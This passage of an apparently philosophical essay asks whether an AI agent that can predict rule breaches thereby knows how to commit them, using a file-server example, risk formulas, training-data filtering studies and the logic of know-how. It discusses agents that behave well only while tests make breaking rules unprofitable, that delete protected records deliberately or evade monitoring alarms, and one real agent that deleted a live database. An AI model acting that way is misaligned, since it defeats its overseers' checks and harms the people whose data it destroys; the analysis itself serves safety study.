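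On the file server, the two interpretations describe different failures. Under the first, the agent knows that the company forbids deleting payroll records, but following that rule is not one of its goals. Under Barnett's, the programmers have given the agent the rule "never use the delete command on a protected folder", and it follows that rule. It knows that the clean-up script will wipe the payroll archive through the link and that the company would object, but it runs the script because the written rule permits it. To avoid this second failure, the agent would need a motive to do what the company meant, since a stronger motive to follow the written rule would not help.

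Barnett then argued that language models had made part of the problem look easier. He distinguished the task of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the task of getting an AI to care about maximising it. He argued that Yudkowsky's institute had expected both to be hard. Nate Soares, another researcher there, had said in a 2017 talk that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is ordered to fill a cauldron and floods the room, was a fairly realistic depiction of AI. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones fairly well when asked, and it usually did what users meant rather than what they literally said.

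Barnett's claim was about behaviour as well as understanding. He wrote that GPT-4 "literally executes your intended instructions in practice", though he did not claim that it cared about maximising human value. According to his summary, the people he was answering replied that they had always thought the hard part was getting an AI to care. Soares recalled that earlier researchers had assumed an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and observing people. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

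A year later Barnett said his careless wording had caused some of the confusion. He restated his point that theorists around 2015 had often imagined a general AI that followed a slightly wrong goal to extremes, and that current language models did not typically behave that way. One reviewer of the post agreed that many people had changed their minds about how hard it would be to extract human values safely, and found the defensive reaction to Barnett unhelpful.

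If Barnett is right, a model that knows what people mean may often care about it too, because the training that teaches it what they mean can also teach it to act accordingly. This helps the motivational reply, but doing what a user intends is different from keeping a rule. If a clerk asks for the payroll records to be destroyed, an agent that follows the clerk's intentions will break the company's rule. And a model that usually does what people mean could still have a value of *m* too high for work in which deliberate breaches are very harmful.

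### What the reply has to assume

The claim that knowledge is harmless without a motive is conditional, so it can be true even of an agent that has the motive. Designers who use it to justify letting an agent learn the boundary need separate evidence that *m* is low enough.

How low *m* must be depends on the stakes. On the file server, if a deliberate breach is 100 times worse than an accident, a perfect breach predictor reduces the risk only if *m* is below about one in 300. By a statistical rule of thumb, to show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below some value, a tester needs about three divided by that value in independent trials, without a single failure. For one in 300, that means about 900 clean runs. If only one action in a thousand is a breach, the threshold is about one in 100,000, and the tester needs about 300,000 clean runs.

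The test runs also have to resemble real use, which isn't possible for the most dangerous actions. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this the central difficulty. Relying on an AI's motives means giving it options that could lead to a loss of human control and trusting it to reject them. Designers can't safely offer it the real options as a test. They can offer imitations, but an agent that reasons like Holmes's bad man would behave well for as long as it expected to lose more than it gained by breaking the rule.

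The second difficulty comes from Hume's own argument. He concluded that reason can't produce an act of will, and inferred that it can't prevent one either, since only a contrary impulse can oppose a passion. So if knowing a rule's boundary doesn't motivate an agent to cross it, that knowledge doesn't motivate the agent to stay within it either. An agent that wants disk space and is indifferent to the rule will delete the payroll archive whenever that is the best way to free space, even if it has been told that the archive is protected.

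Having no wish to break the rule is therefore not enough. The table shows how a perfect breach predictor affects three agents on the file server, where two of the eight actions are breaches. Each agent chooses at random except where its knowledge and its attitude to the rule lead it to prefer some actions.

| What the agent wants | Chance of a breach without knowledge | Chance of a breach with perfect knowledge |
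|---|---|---|
| To keep the rule | 1 in 4 | 0 |
| Neither to keep it nor to break it | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| To break the rule | 1 in 4 | 1 |

For the indifferent agent, the knowledge is harmless and also useless. Its breaches would now count as deliberate, because it knows what it is choosing, but they do no more damage than before. All the benefit of knowledge comes from agents that want to keep the rule. Let *k* be the chance that an agent does, let *m* here count only agents that seek breaches out, and let *p* again be the share of actions that are breaches. Knowledge then lowers the risk only if

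*m* × *W* < *k* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The previous section's condition is the special case where *k* is 1. If only half of agents want to keep the rule and the rest are indifferent or hostile, the tolerable value of *m* is also halved.

Defenders of the reply can accept the symmetry, because they never meant that an agent without motives would be safe. Aristotle's just person and Yudkowsky's AI that wants its off-switch both have a motive to stay within the boundary, and knowing where it is lets them act on that motive. Someone who holds the Socratic view can deny the gap altogether, but only by counting the right motive as part of knowing the good. The designer then has to teach the agent that motive as well as where the boundary is.

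They also have a partial answer to the problem of evidence, which is that the motive doesn't have to be noble, or even human. Hart's judges can apply the law faithfully for their salaries, and Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This gives designers an easier target than perfect values, but it also makes the choice of test cases more important. A motive that holds only for certain inputs will keep an AI from deleting the payroll archive only if those inputs include the situations in which the AI would gain by deleting it.

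## The case for keeping breaches out of an agent's knowledge or planning

Even hundreds of thousands of test runs without a breach may leave out the situations in which an agent has the most to gain from one. Supporters of limitation conclude that an agent's motives are too uncertain to be the only safeguard. They want the agent to be safe even if its motives turn out to be bad.

One way to prevent breaches is to withhold information, so that an agent that wanted to break the rule would not know how. In the file server example, the company could avoid telling the agent that the payroll archive exists. Another way is to keep breaches out of the agent's planning. The agent would then know about the archive but would drop any plan that touched it before working out how much space the plan would free.

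### When ignorance is safer

Withholding information has a drawback, because an agent that doesn't know about the payroll archive is more likely to delete it by accident. We can compare this drawback with the benefit using the formula risk = *a* + *m* × *s* × *W*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowing the boundary cuts the chance of an accidental breach, *a*, from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, but raises the chance that a deliberate attempt succeeds, *s*, from 10 percent to 90 percent. The chance of a bad motive, *m*, is 0.1 percent in both cases.

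| Agent | Risk from accidents | Risk from deliberate breaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.02 | 0.001 × 0.1 × *W* | 0.02 + 0.0001*W* |
| Informed | 0.001 | 0.001 × 0.9 × *W* | 0.001 + 0.0009*W* |

Ignorance adds 0.019 to the risk from accidents and subtracts 0.0008 × *W* from the risk from deliberate breaches. It is safer only if *W* is greater than 0.019 / 0.0008, meaning a deliberate breach is more than about 24 times as bad as an accidental one. If *m* is 1 percent, this threshold falls to about 2.4.

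For a server with good backups, a deliberate deletion may not be 24 times worse than an accident, in which case the company would do better to inform its agent. But when the worst deliberate act is a catastrophe, with *W* at 1,000 for example, keeping the agent ignorant is safer once *m* passes about one in 42,000.

The comparison assumes that learning about breaches leaves *m* unchanged and that withholding information keeps *s* at 10 percent. If a hostile agent could find out enough to succeed 60 percent of the time, *W* would have to exceed about 63 for withholding information to be the better choice, and there would be just as many accidents as before. The case for withholding information therefore depends on how long the agent stays ignorant.

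### Leaving part of the world out of the model

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes the most thorough kind of withholding, in which an AI does not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or uses only a crude model that limits the accuracy of its predictions. An AI that could rewrite its own code would also have to not want to model that part, since otherwise it might drop the exclusion from its next version.

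Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to build a lasting exclusion. The obvious obstacle, he thought, is that most facts are linked to many others. He imagined an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in your basement. But the contents of a basement affect the electricity bill and what people carry up the stairs. An AI that tries to predict those things accurately would tend to build something that works as a model of the basement, even if it isn't officially one.

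His other example was a brilliant mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. The mathematician would have to avoid "casting out nines", or adding up a number's digits, because 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 shows that 333 is divisible by nine. Multiplying 3 by 111 would also reveal that 333 isn't prime. The designers would therefore have to keep the mathematician from knowing other related things too.

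The same thing could happen on the file server. Suppose the agent can't see the payroll archive but has to predict when the disk will fill up. The disk has 500 gigabytes in use, the visible folders add up to 300, and the difference grows at the end of every month. An agent that predicts disk use well will soon include a hidden 200-gigabyte store in its calculations. Knowing that the store holds payroll records would make the agent careful, but it knows only that there is something large to delete, which might tempt it.

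Yudkowsky did not think the objection ruled out such exclusions. Most practical reasons for excluding a domain only require the AI's model of it to stay poor enough, and designers may accept somewhat worse predictions elsewhere to keep it that way.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* applies the idea to minds. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks on command. A behaviorist genie would model minds using only an approved set of simple models. It would be bad at manipulating its programmers because it would not understand them well enough, and it would never simulate a person in enough detail that the simulation might be a person. It could still be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology.

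To build one, designers would need a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a human or anything humans even partly affect, which includes most of what happens on an office server. Human monitors could approve each new topic, but they could not keep up with an AI that opened a new one every second. According to Arbital, it should be easier to stop an AI from modelling distant alien civilisations, because none are visible and leaving them out should not disturb the rest of its model. The linked-facts objection is thus much stronger for some domains than for others. The payroll archive is more like the basement than the aliens, because it shares a disk with the files the agent is supposed to manage.

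The restriction would also make a behaviorist genie less useful, because it could not help its makers with cognitive science or with working out what people value. A reader commented below the page that people were unlikely to accept this loss for the sake of safety. The reader added that if an AI becomes uncontrollable as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This second criticism is convincing if the AI's safety depends on the restriction alone, but weaker if the restriction backs up motives that designers already have some reason to trust.

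### Rules that citizens should not hear

Criminal law offers a parallel in which the withheld information is about enforcement. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) started from Jeremy Bentham's distinction between "Let no man steal", which is addressed to everyone, and the instruction to hang convicted thieves, which is addressed to the judge. Dan-Cohen called rules for the public "conduct rules" and rules for officials "decision rules". He then imagined a world of "acoustic separation", in which the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms and each group hears only its own rules.

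His main example is duress, the defence that someone committed a crime because of a threat. Opponents of the defence want the law to be firmest when the temptation is strongest. Supporters think it unfair to punish people for giving in to pressure that might have overcome the judge too. In the world of soundproof rooms, judges would know about the defence and the public would not. People under threat would have as much reason as possible to resist, and those who gave in would still receive mercy.

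Dan-Cohen thought that real societies have partial acoustic separation and that legal systems sometimes use it. He found the practice compatible with the rule of law but morally troubling, and he did not endorse it. He also noticed that even if judges never explained their decisions, the public might be able to guess the hidden rules from the pattern of outcomes, a weakness that resembles the linked-facts objection.

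Dan-Cohen's citizens know that theft is a crime but not how the courts treat some of the people who commit it. Withholding this kind of information from an AI agent should cause few accidents. To avoid deleting protected records, the agent has to know which records are protected, but not which deletions the company's monitoring would miss. Slavkovik and colleagues' agent could not have given quiet posting its extra points without knowing that it was harder to detect. Secrecy about enforcement can therefore lower *s* with almost no increase in *a*, at least until the agent has seen enough alarms to work out what triggers them.

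### Filtering what a model learns

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well withholding works on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and train further. Developers had added earlier safeguards after the main training, and several hundred steps of further training were generally enough to undo them. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the hazardous material from the data before training began.

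They chose biology related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A simple filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter version of their method removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the innocent ones. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The two-step filter used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

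Measuring what the models didn't know was hard, because always picking the longest answer on the standard four-option test of this knowledge gets 46 percent right. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

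The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to break the added safeguards, but it didn't teach the filtered models the missing biology. An attacker would also need good training data, which O'Brien and colleagues thought could cost tens of thousands of dollars to collect.

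The filtered models still answered well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, could prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passage. An agent with a search tool can find such passages, so filtering may keep *s* low for a model that works from memory but do much less for the same model with access to the web. O'Brien and colleagues also saw a use for this weakness, since a company that runs a model on its own servers could let it consult a library of hazardous material only when it is working for trusted users.

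The filter removed hazardous science but not knowledge of the rules. A model can know that it must not help anyone build a weapon and still be unable to help. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore good evidence for withholding the means of a breach, but no evidence for hiding the boundary. Few people need to know how to make a virus more dangerous in order to avoid doing so by accident, so the filter could lower *s* without much effect on *a*. But on the file server, a saboteur and an agent trying to keep the records safe would both want to know that the clean-up script follows a link into the payroll archive.

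Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, but needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request.

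Later work has made the ignorance last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted them to be worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much training on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression did some harm to the knowledge they wanted to keep, but the trade-off improved as the models grew. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens rather than whole documents.

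Research on filters that remove low-quality text gives some reason to doubt that filtering will keep hazardous knowledge out of larger models. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, did better with no filter. These models even learned from documents whose words were in random order. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris", which suggests a connection between them. If models can learn from such text, a filter for hazardous knowledge would have to catch passing mentions as well as textbooks.

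O'Brien and colleagues were similarly surprised when they added deliberately false biology documents to the training data. They expected the documents to reduce the models' knowledge, but the models' scores often rose. They suspected that even false documents gave the models enough exposure to the subject to improve their guesses.

### Knowing a breach without considering it

An agent that knows the boundary but never treats a breach as an option could avoid both accidents and sabotage. If keeping breaches out of deliberation made the informed agent ten times less likely to aim at one, *m* would fall to 0.01 percent and the agent's total risk would be 0.001 + 0.00009*W*. This is lower than the ignorant agent's risk of 0.02 + 0.0001*W* for any value of *W*.

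Several philosophers have described people like this. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that a courageous person does not weigh the danger against the reasons for standing firm. The need to stay "silences" the danger, so that it does not count at that moment as a reason to leave. Someone who has to overcome an inclination to run away shows only what Aristotle called continence.

The difference would matter for the software agent that values a full clean-up at 10 and a partial one at 6, and keeps the rule when the penalty is 5. If the disk becomes so full that a full clean-up is worth 12, the forbidden plan is worth 7 after the penalty, which is more than 6, so the agent deletes the records. An agent that silenced such reasons would give no value to space gained by deleting protected records, so the forbidden plan would be worth 6 minus the penalty, however full the disk became.

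In *The price of virtue*, Baxley rejects the view that virtue silences competing considerations. Doing the right thing can mean giving up something of value, and a wise person recognises the loss. A company would also want its agent to recognise the drawbacks of following a rule, so that it could warn someone that the payroll records it had to keep were about to fill the disk. But silencing can mean either that the agent sees no reason to delete the records or that it feels no temptation to delete them. Safety requires only the second, which would still let the agent report the problem in full.

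In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) went further and argued that some actions should be unthinkable. He discussed Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agreed that the preference involves no logical mistake, but said that anyone who had it would be crazy. He thought something would also be wrong with a person who carefully considered the trade before rejecting it, because a rational person would not have to deliberate. Such a person has the power and skill to do many things that he could never bring himself to do, so in the formula *s* may be high while *m* is zero.

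In *Moral incapacity* (online edition, 2010), the English philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about people of whom we say, usually as praise, that they could not do a certain thing. He began by setting aside the person who could not do it because it would never enter his head. That person is the closest human equivalent of an AI with an epistemic exclusion. Williams said that being incapable of thinking of something may be a virtue but can also be a failing, such as "a kind of feebleness".

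Williams was more interested in people who do think of the act. As Roman Altshuler explains in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013), Williams thought a moral incapacity usually expresses the conclusion of a deliberation, in which someone considers an act and discovers that he can't do it. The incapacity can then work as an "excluder", which removes the act from later deliberations before they begin.

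Altshuler also points out that someone who is morally incapable of defrauding a friend might still do it by accident, by signing a letter without realising what it would lead to. The incapacity applies only to what a person does intentionally. Similarly, an agent that could never bring itself to delete the payroll archive will still run the clean-up script if it doesn't know about the link. An agent that keeps breaches out of its deliberation therefore still needs a good breach predictor, because it has to recognise a breach before it can exclude it.

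Steinberg (2026), in *Unthinkable actions*, defines an action as unthinkable for a person if she judges that she should never treat anything as a reason for doing it. Steinberg adds that a theory of the unthinkable must allow that people may sometimes do such things anyway, so judging an action unthinkable does not guarantee that a person won't do it.

All of these people stay within the boundary because of their character. A machine like them would be an especially reliable example of what the motivational reply recommends, but it would become unsafe if its character changed. Limitation was supposed to protect against bad motives as well, and for that the exclusion would have to come from how the agent plans rather than what it cares about.

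### Searches within searches

Arbital describes an AI as a set of searches through possible strategies. Under the non-adversarial principle, designers should not run a search for harmful strategies, even if they expect it to fail. The principle therefore applies to the AI's planning itself.

A search for a way onto the Internet might find something the designers had overlooked, such as producing mobile phone signals by varying the timing of memory accesses. Arbital adds that this example is no longer unexpected, since people have already thought of any strategy they can write down. Designers are also responsible for every computation they start, and the best result they can hope for from a search for ways to defeat them is wasted computing power.

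The main difficulty, which Arbital acknowledges, is that many useful searches include searches that designers don't want. An AI that looks for ways to fetch coffee will, if it is clever enough, also look for ways to avoid being shut down. On the file server, an agent trying to free as much space as possible will compare the largest folders, and the payroll archive may be the largest. The planner could check each option with a breach predictor and discard the breaches, but only after the search has found them. If the planner considers only approved actions, it will miss innocent ways to save space. It may also approve the harmful clean-up script because the script looks harmless.

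In a 2026 debate about whether powerful AIs will seek power, one participant replied that a capable agent need not search for whichever actions best achieve its goal. A programming agent that reasoned purely from consequences would look for the actions most likely to get the software written, and might notice that taking over the world was one of them. An agent with what the participant called "shaped cognition" has instead learned from its training to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It could understand the argument for taking over the world, and even find it logically sound, without being moved to act on it. Human experts often work this way too, seeing at once the right move that a novice has to reason out.

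A critic in the same debate answered that reasoning about consequences is so powerful that someone will build systems that do it, even if the first capable AIs do not. The defender of shaped cognition conceded that people could not have reached the Moon without such reasoning, and that shaped cognition probably includes some of it on a small scale. The defender was also unwilling to risk building a general AI based on the argument.

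Shaped cognition plausibly explains how an agent could leave breaches out of its planning in everyday work, as with the person whose long experience rules out deleting a live database. But an agent may reach a breach with only a little reasoning about how to achieve its goal. By the founder's account, the PocketOS agent chose its deletion as a way to fix a login problem. Training would therefore have to shape what an agent does after its usual methods fail, when it starts to look for others.

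## Whether telling breaches apart is knowing how to commit one

According to the dual-use argument, an agent that can predict breaches can therefore commit them. This may not follow, because an agent can "single out" the breaching actions in more than one sense. Supporters of the motivational reply and of limitation mostly accept the inference and look for safety elsewhere.

*Beyond knowing that* (Wang, 2016) surveys the logic of phrases such as "know whether", "know who" and "know how". The field began with the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka, who in 1962 treated knowledge as the elimination of uncertainty. On his definition, an agent knows that something is true if it is true in every possible situation the agent cannot rule out.

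### Knowing whether, knowing that and knowing which

Let K mean "the agent knows that" and let B(*x*) mean "action *x* is a breach". An agent on the file server, with its eight actions and two breaches, could have any of the following kinds of knowledge.

| What the agent knows | In symbols | On the file server |
|---|---|---|
| Of every action, whether it is a breach | for every *x*, K B(*x*) or K not-B(*x*) | It sorts all eight actions correctly |
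| That some action is a breach | K (for some *x*, B(*x*)) | An administrator has warned it that something on its list deletes protected records |
| Of a particular action, that it is a breach | for some *x*, K B(*x*) | It knows that the command to delete the invoice folder is forbidden |

The last two are easy to confuse. In an example Wang takes from Hintikka, I may know that someone murdered a man without knowing who did it. An agent that has heard only the administrator's warning is in the same position.

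The core of the dual-use argument is that an agent with the knowledge in the top row also has the knowledge in the bottom row, provided that one of its actions really is a breach. Call that action *b*. The proof takes one line:

The agent knows either that *b* is a breach or that it is not. Since *b* is a breach, and nobody can know a falsehood, the agent knows that *b* is a breach.

This inference is valid for any agent, regardless of how simple it is or what its motives are. It also holds with less knowledge than the top row describes. A predictor that reads only the names of commands misses one of the two breaches, but it still identifies the other, which is enough for a saboteur.

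In this logic, knowing whether something is true is equivalent to knowing whether it is false. Every action is either permitted or forbidden, so an agent that knows whether each action is permitted also knows whether each is forbidden. This inference doesn't require a theory of definitions, which Aristotle needed to explain why a doctor who understands health also understands disease.

An agent can also learn whether an action is a breach without asking directly. Wang imagines a student who wants to know whether he has passed an exam but doesn't want to ask the teacher outright. On the file server, the agent could ask whether at least one of the clean-up script and the nightly backup job deletes protected records. It could then ask whether the script does if the backup job does. If both answers are yes, the script deletes protected records. If either answer is no, it doesn't. So if the company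 answered these two questions but refused any about the script alone, the agent would still find out.

### Is a known breach a known way to break the rule?

The proof shows that the agent knows a fact about *b*. The dual-use argument also requires that the agent can use that fact. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing facts.

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued, starting from grammar, that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. Someone who knows where to see a film knows an answer to the question of where to see it, so someone who knows how to ride a bicycle should know an answer to the question of how to ride one. Boylan restates their account in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able* (2024). On this account, a person knows how to do something if there is some way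 of doing it that she knows to be a way for her to do it, and she grasps this under a "practical mode of presentation".

The last condition deals with an obvious counterexample. Hannah can't ride a bicycle. She watches John ride one, and he tells her truthfully that this is a way for her to ride too. She now knows the relevant fact, but she would still fall off. Stanley and Williamson answered that she does not yet grasp the fact in the practical way a cyclist does.

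Critics object that this practical grasp is obscure, or that it is just know-how under another name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can execute. On that proposal, a software agent has a practical grasp of any command it can issue. If it knows that the clean-up script is a way to delete protected records, and can run the script, it knows how to break the rule. For actions on the agent's list, Stanley and Williamson's account therefore supports the dual-use argument.

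However, the agent must know the breach in a form it can execute. Hintikka pointed out that naming the right person is not always enough for knowing who someone is. If I ask who gave the first speech, "the first speaker" is a correct but useless answer. Likewise, an agent that knows only that "whatever deletes the payroll archive" is a breach has learned nothing beyond the rule itself. It also needs to know which command fits that description.

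Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that practical grasp does not adequately answer cases like Hannah's, and that it seems possible to know that something is a way to swim without knowing how to swim. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes his example of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory. She learns from a recording that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, yet she would drown if thrown into the pool. Even if Glick is right about swimming, which requires continuous control of a body, the gap between knowing a way to do something and knowing how to do it is small for an agent that only has to send a line of text.

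### Ryle's chess player

Gilbert Ryle rejected the idea that know-how consists of knowing facts. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) described a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he still plays badly. He may not recall the right maxim at the right moment, or he may not see how to apply it.

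Giving him more facts would not help. Ryle compared him to a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but can't see that one follows from the other. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as a further fact and still can't draw the conclusion, and the same happens with every fact the teacher adds. Ryle concluded that applying what one knows is a skill that more facts can't replace.

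On Ryle's account, even a complete list of breaches would not by itself amount to knowing how to commit one. But any agent that acts already has some skill in turning facts into actions. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot, for example, needed no new skill to do harm once its aim had changed. So for breaches already on an agent's list, Ryle's objection barely weakens the dual-use argument.

The objection is much stronger when the agent has to plan and carry out the breach itself. Permanently destroying the payroll records might mean finding every backup, choosing the order in which to erase them and reacting when something goes wrong. An agent could classify each step correctly and still be bad at combining them, just as Ryle's opponent is bad at chess.

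Ryle's view also casts doubt on the argument's premise that an agent must predict breaches to avoid them. He wrote of rules of inference that "knowing a rule is knowing how", and he thought people show this knowledge by following the rule. Someone can reason well without having heard of formal logic, and an agent might likewise follow the company's rule skilfully without consulting a list of breaches. But Ryle added that a good reasoner detects and corrects fallacies as well as avoiding them, so he did not think such a skill leaves people unable to recognise violations.

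### Know-how without ability, and ability without know-how

An agent that knows how to break the rule may still be unable to break it. Boylan discusses a version of Stanley and Williamson's injured pianist, in which Rachmaninov permanently damages a finger. He remembers perfectly how he used to play his Third Piano Concerto but can no longer manage some of the runs. In one sense he still knows how to play it. But if he is choosing a programme for next month's tour, it seems right to say that he knows how to play only his Preludes. Boylan concludes that claims about know-how have two readings, and that only one implies ability.

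In *Knowing How and Being Able*, Barker (2024) says the debate is really about the reading of "knows how" that implies ability. Her main case is Pat, a ski instructor who has taught Olympic competitors stunts that he has never been able to do. When researchers put the case to 190 people, 81 percent judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he can't do them. Barker replies that Pat knows how one could do the stunts, which is what his students need, but not how he himself could do them.

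If the company withdraws the agent's permission to delete anything, the agent is in a better position than either man. It resembles the chef in another of Boylan's examples, who still has the skill to cook ratatouille but has run out of ingredients, and can cook it again once someone buys more. The agent likewise keeps its know-how and could use it if an administrator restored access by mistake. In the formula for risk, removing permission therefore lowers *s*, the chance that a deliberate breach succeeds, only while the restriction holds.

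The opposite case, ability without know-how, describes accidental breaches well. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives an example from Katherine Hawley. Susie smokes to annoy Joe. He doesn't mind the smoke, but she unconsciously taps her cigarette packet whenever she smokes, and the tapping infuriates him. She succeeds every time but does not know how to annoy him. An agent that runs the clean-up script without knowing about the link can delete the payroll archive in the same sense. Telling it about the link gives it no new power over the server, but it can now delete the archive on purpose.

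### Plans that cannot fail

Logicians have tried to define know-how precisely enough for machines. Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, proposed a definition that Areces, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete*, describe as a standard formalisation. An agent knows how to achieve a goal from a given starting condition if there is a single sequence of actions that meets two requirements in every situation satisfying that condition:

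- the agent can always carry the sequence through to the end, whatever happens along the way;
- the sequence always ends with the goal achieved.

The definition excludes lucky successes. Someone who buys the winning lottery ticket didn't know how to win, because nothing she did guaranteed it. The definition also requires one plan that works in every situation the agent might be in. Wang's example is a doctor whose patient has a symptom with two possible causes. Each cause has a cure, but the cures consist of the same two steps in opposite orders, and the wrong order may kill the patient. The doctor knows that a cure exists but not how to cure the patient.

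Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017), in *Strategically Knowing How*, allow plans that branch according to what the agent finds out. In their example, a doctor wants to relieve a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy. Pills are certain to work if there is no allergy, and surgery if there is one. If an allergy test is available, the doctor can plan to test first and then choose the treatment, and she knows this plan will succeed. Without the test, she knows only that some treatment would work.

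Under these definitions, if the agent on the file server knows that running the clean-up script will delete protected records, it knows how to delete them, because running the script is a one-step plan that always achieves the deletion. If it knows only that one of two scripts follows the link to the payroll archive, it can read both to find out which one does before choosing. Permission to read files can therefore turn knowledge that a breach exists into knowledge of how to commit it.

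Under the same definitions, knowing how to break a rule differs from knowing how to cause harm. A careful company might forbid any script that has even a small chance of deleting payroll records. The agent would then know that running such a script is a breach, and so know how to break the rule. It would not know how to destroy the records, because the script might leave them untouched.

Breaking a rule is also easier than curing a patient because the agent may be able to try every option. If it knows only that at least one of the eight actions on its list is a breach, it can be certain of committing a breach by doing all eight, provided it can carry them out in sequence and none prevents or alters a later one. By Wang's definition, the agent then knows how to break the rule, even though it can't identify any single action as a breach. The doctor can't try both treatments, because the wrong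 one may be fatal, but a saboteur loses little by emptying the cache first. This plan gives the agent no control over which records it destroys or when. Still, hiding which action is the breach protects the records only if the agent has few chances to act.

### Reaching a goal while keeping a condition

People usually care how an agent reaches its goal as well as whether it does. In *Achieving while maintaining*, Li and Wang (2016) therefore added a condition that must hold at every point between the start and the end of the plan. One of their examples is knowing how to get rich without breaking the law.

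The condition covers only the points between the start and the end, so a plan with a single step satisfies it automatically. An agent that deleted the payroll archive with one command would technically have kept every record safe "along the way". Li and Wang fix this by adding the condition to the descriptions of the start and the end. The agent's task on the file server is then to free space while the protected records exist from start to finish.

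To know how to do its job within the rule, the agent needs only one plan that is certain to succeed. If it knows that emptying the cache frees enough space and touches no records, it has such a plan, even if it has no idea what the other seven actions do. Knowing how to comply therefore does not imply knowing how to breach, and the dual-use argument fails for an agent with a sufficiently narrow task.

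A saboteur could use the same kind of condition, for example by deleting the payroll archive while keeping the monitoring system quiet. This is harder than just deleting the archive. An agent might know how to delete the archive and how to avoid alarms, yet have no plan that does both. Fervari and colleagues give a similar example: someone may know how to get drunk and how to drive without knowing how to drive when drunk. A good breach predictor supplies the ability to delete the archive, but not necessarily the ability to do it without setting off alarms, which is what would make a deliberate breach much worse than an accident.

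### A filter that keeps the rule without finding the breaches

An agent can follow the rule and still have several actions to choose from without knowing where the whole boundary lies. A cautious filter accepts only actions it can verify are permitted. Suppose that, on the file server, it accepts four of the six permitted actions. It rejects the two breaches, along with two harmless actions whose effects it can't confirm.

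An agent that follows this filter never breaks the rule. But as far as it can tell, any one of the four rejected actions might be harmless, so there is no action it knows to be a breach. The one-line proof does not apply, because the agent does not know, for every action, whether it is a breach.

The filter still helps a saboteur. An agent that wants to break the rule commits a breach half the time if it picks at random from the four rejected actions, compared with a quarter of the time if it picks from all eight. Each additional permitted action the filter accepts shrinks the rejected group and raises this chance.

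| Permitted actions accepted | Actions rejected | Chance that a random rejected action is a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25% |
| 1 | 7 | 29% (2 in 7) |
| 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 3 | 5 | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 2 | 100% |

The dual-use argument is therefore stronger when an agent uses more of the freedom the rule leaves it. Doing only one safe thing teaches an agent almost nothing about how to misbehave, but if it does everything the rule allows, it has identified the breaches by elimination.

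An agent that doesn't know which actions are breaches could still be very good at committing them. When the filter has accepted five of the six permitted actions, the agent can't yet identify any action as a breach, but if it picked a rejected action at random, it would commit a breach two times out of three. Once the filter has accepted all six, every rejected action is a breach, even if the agent doesn't realise that the filter has accepted every harmless action.

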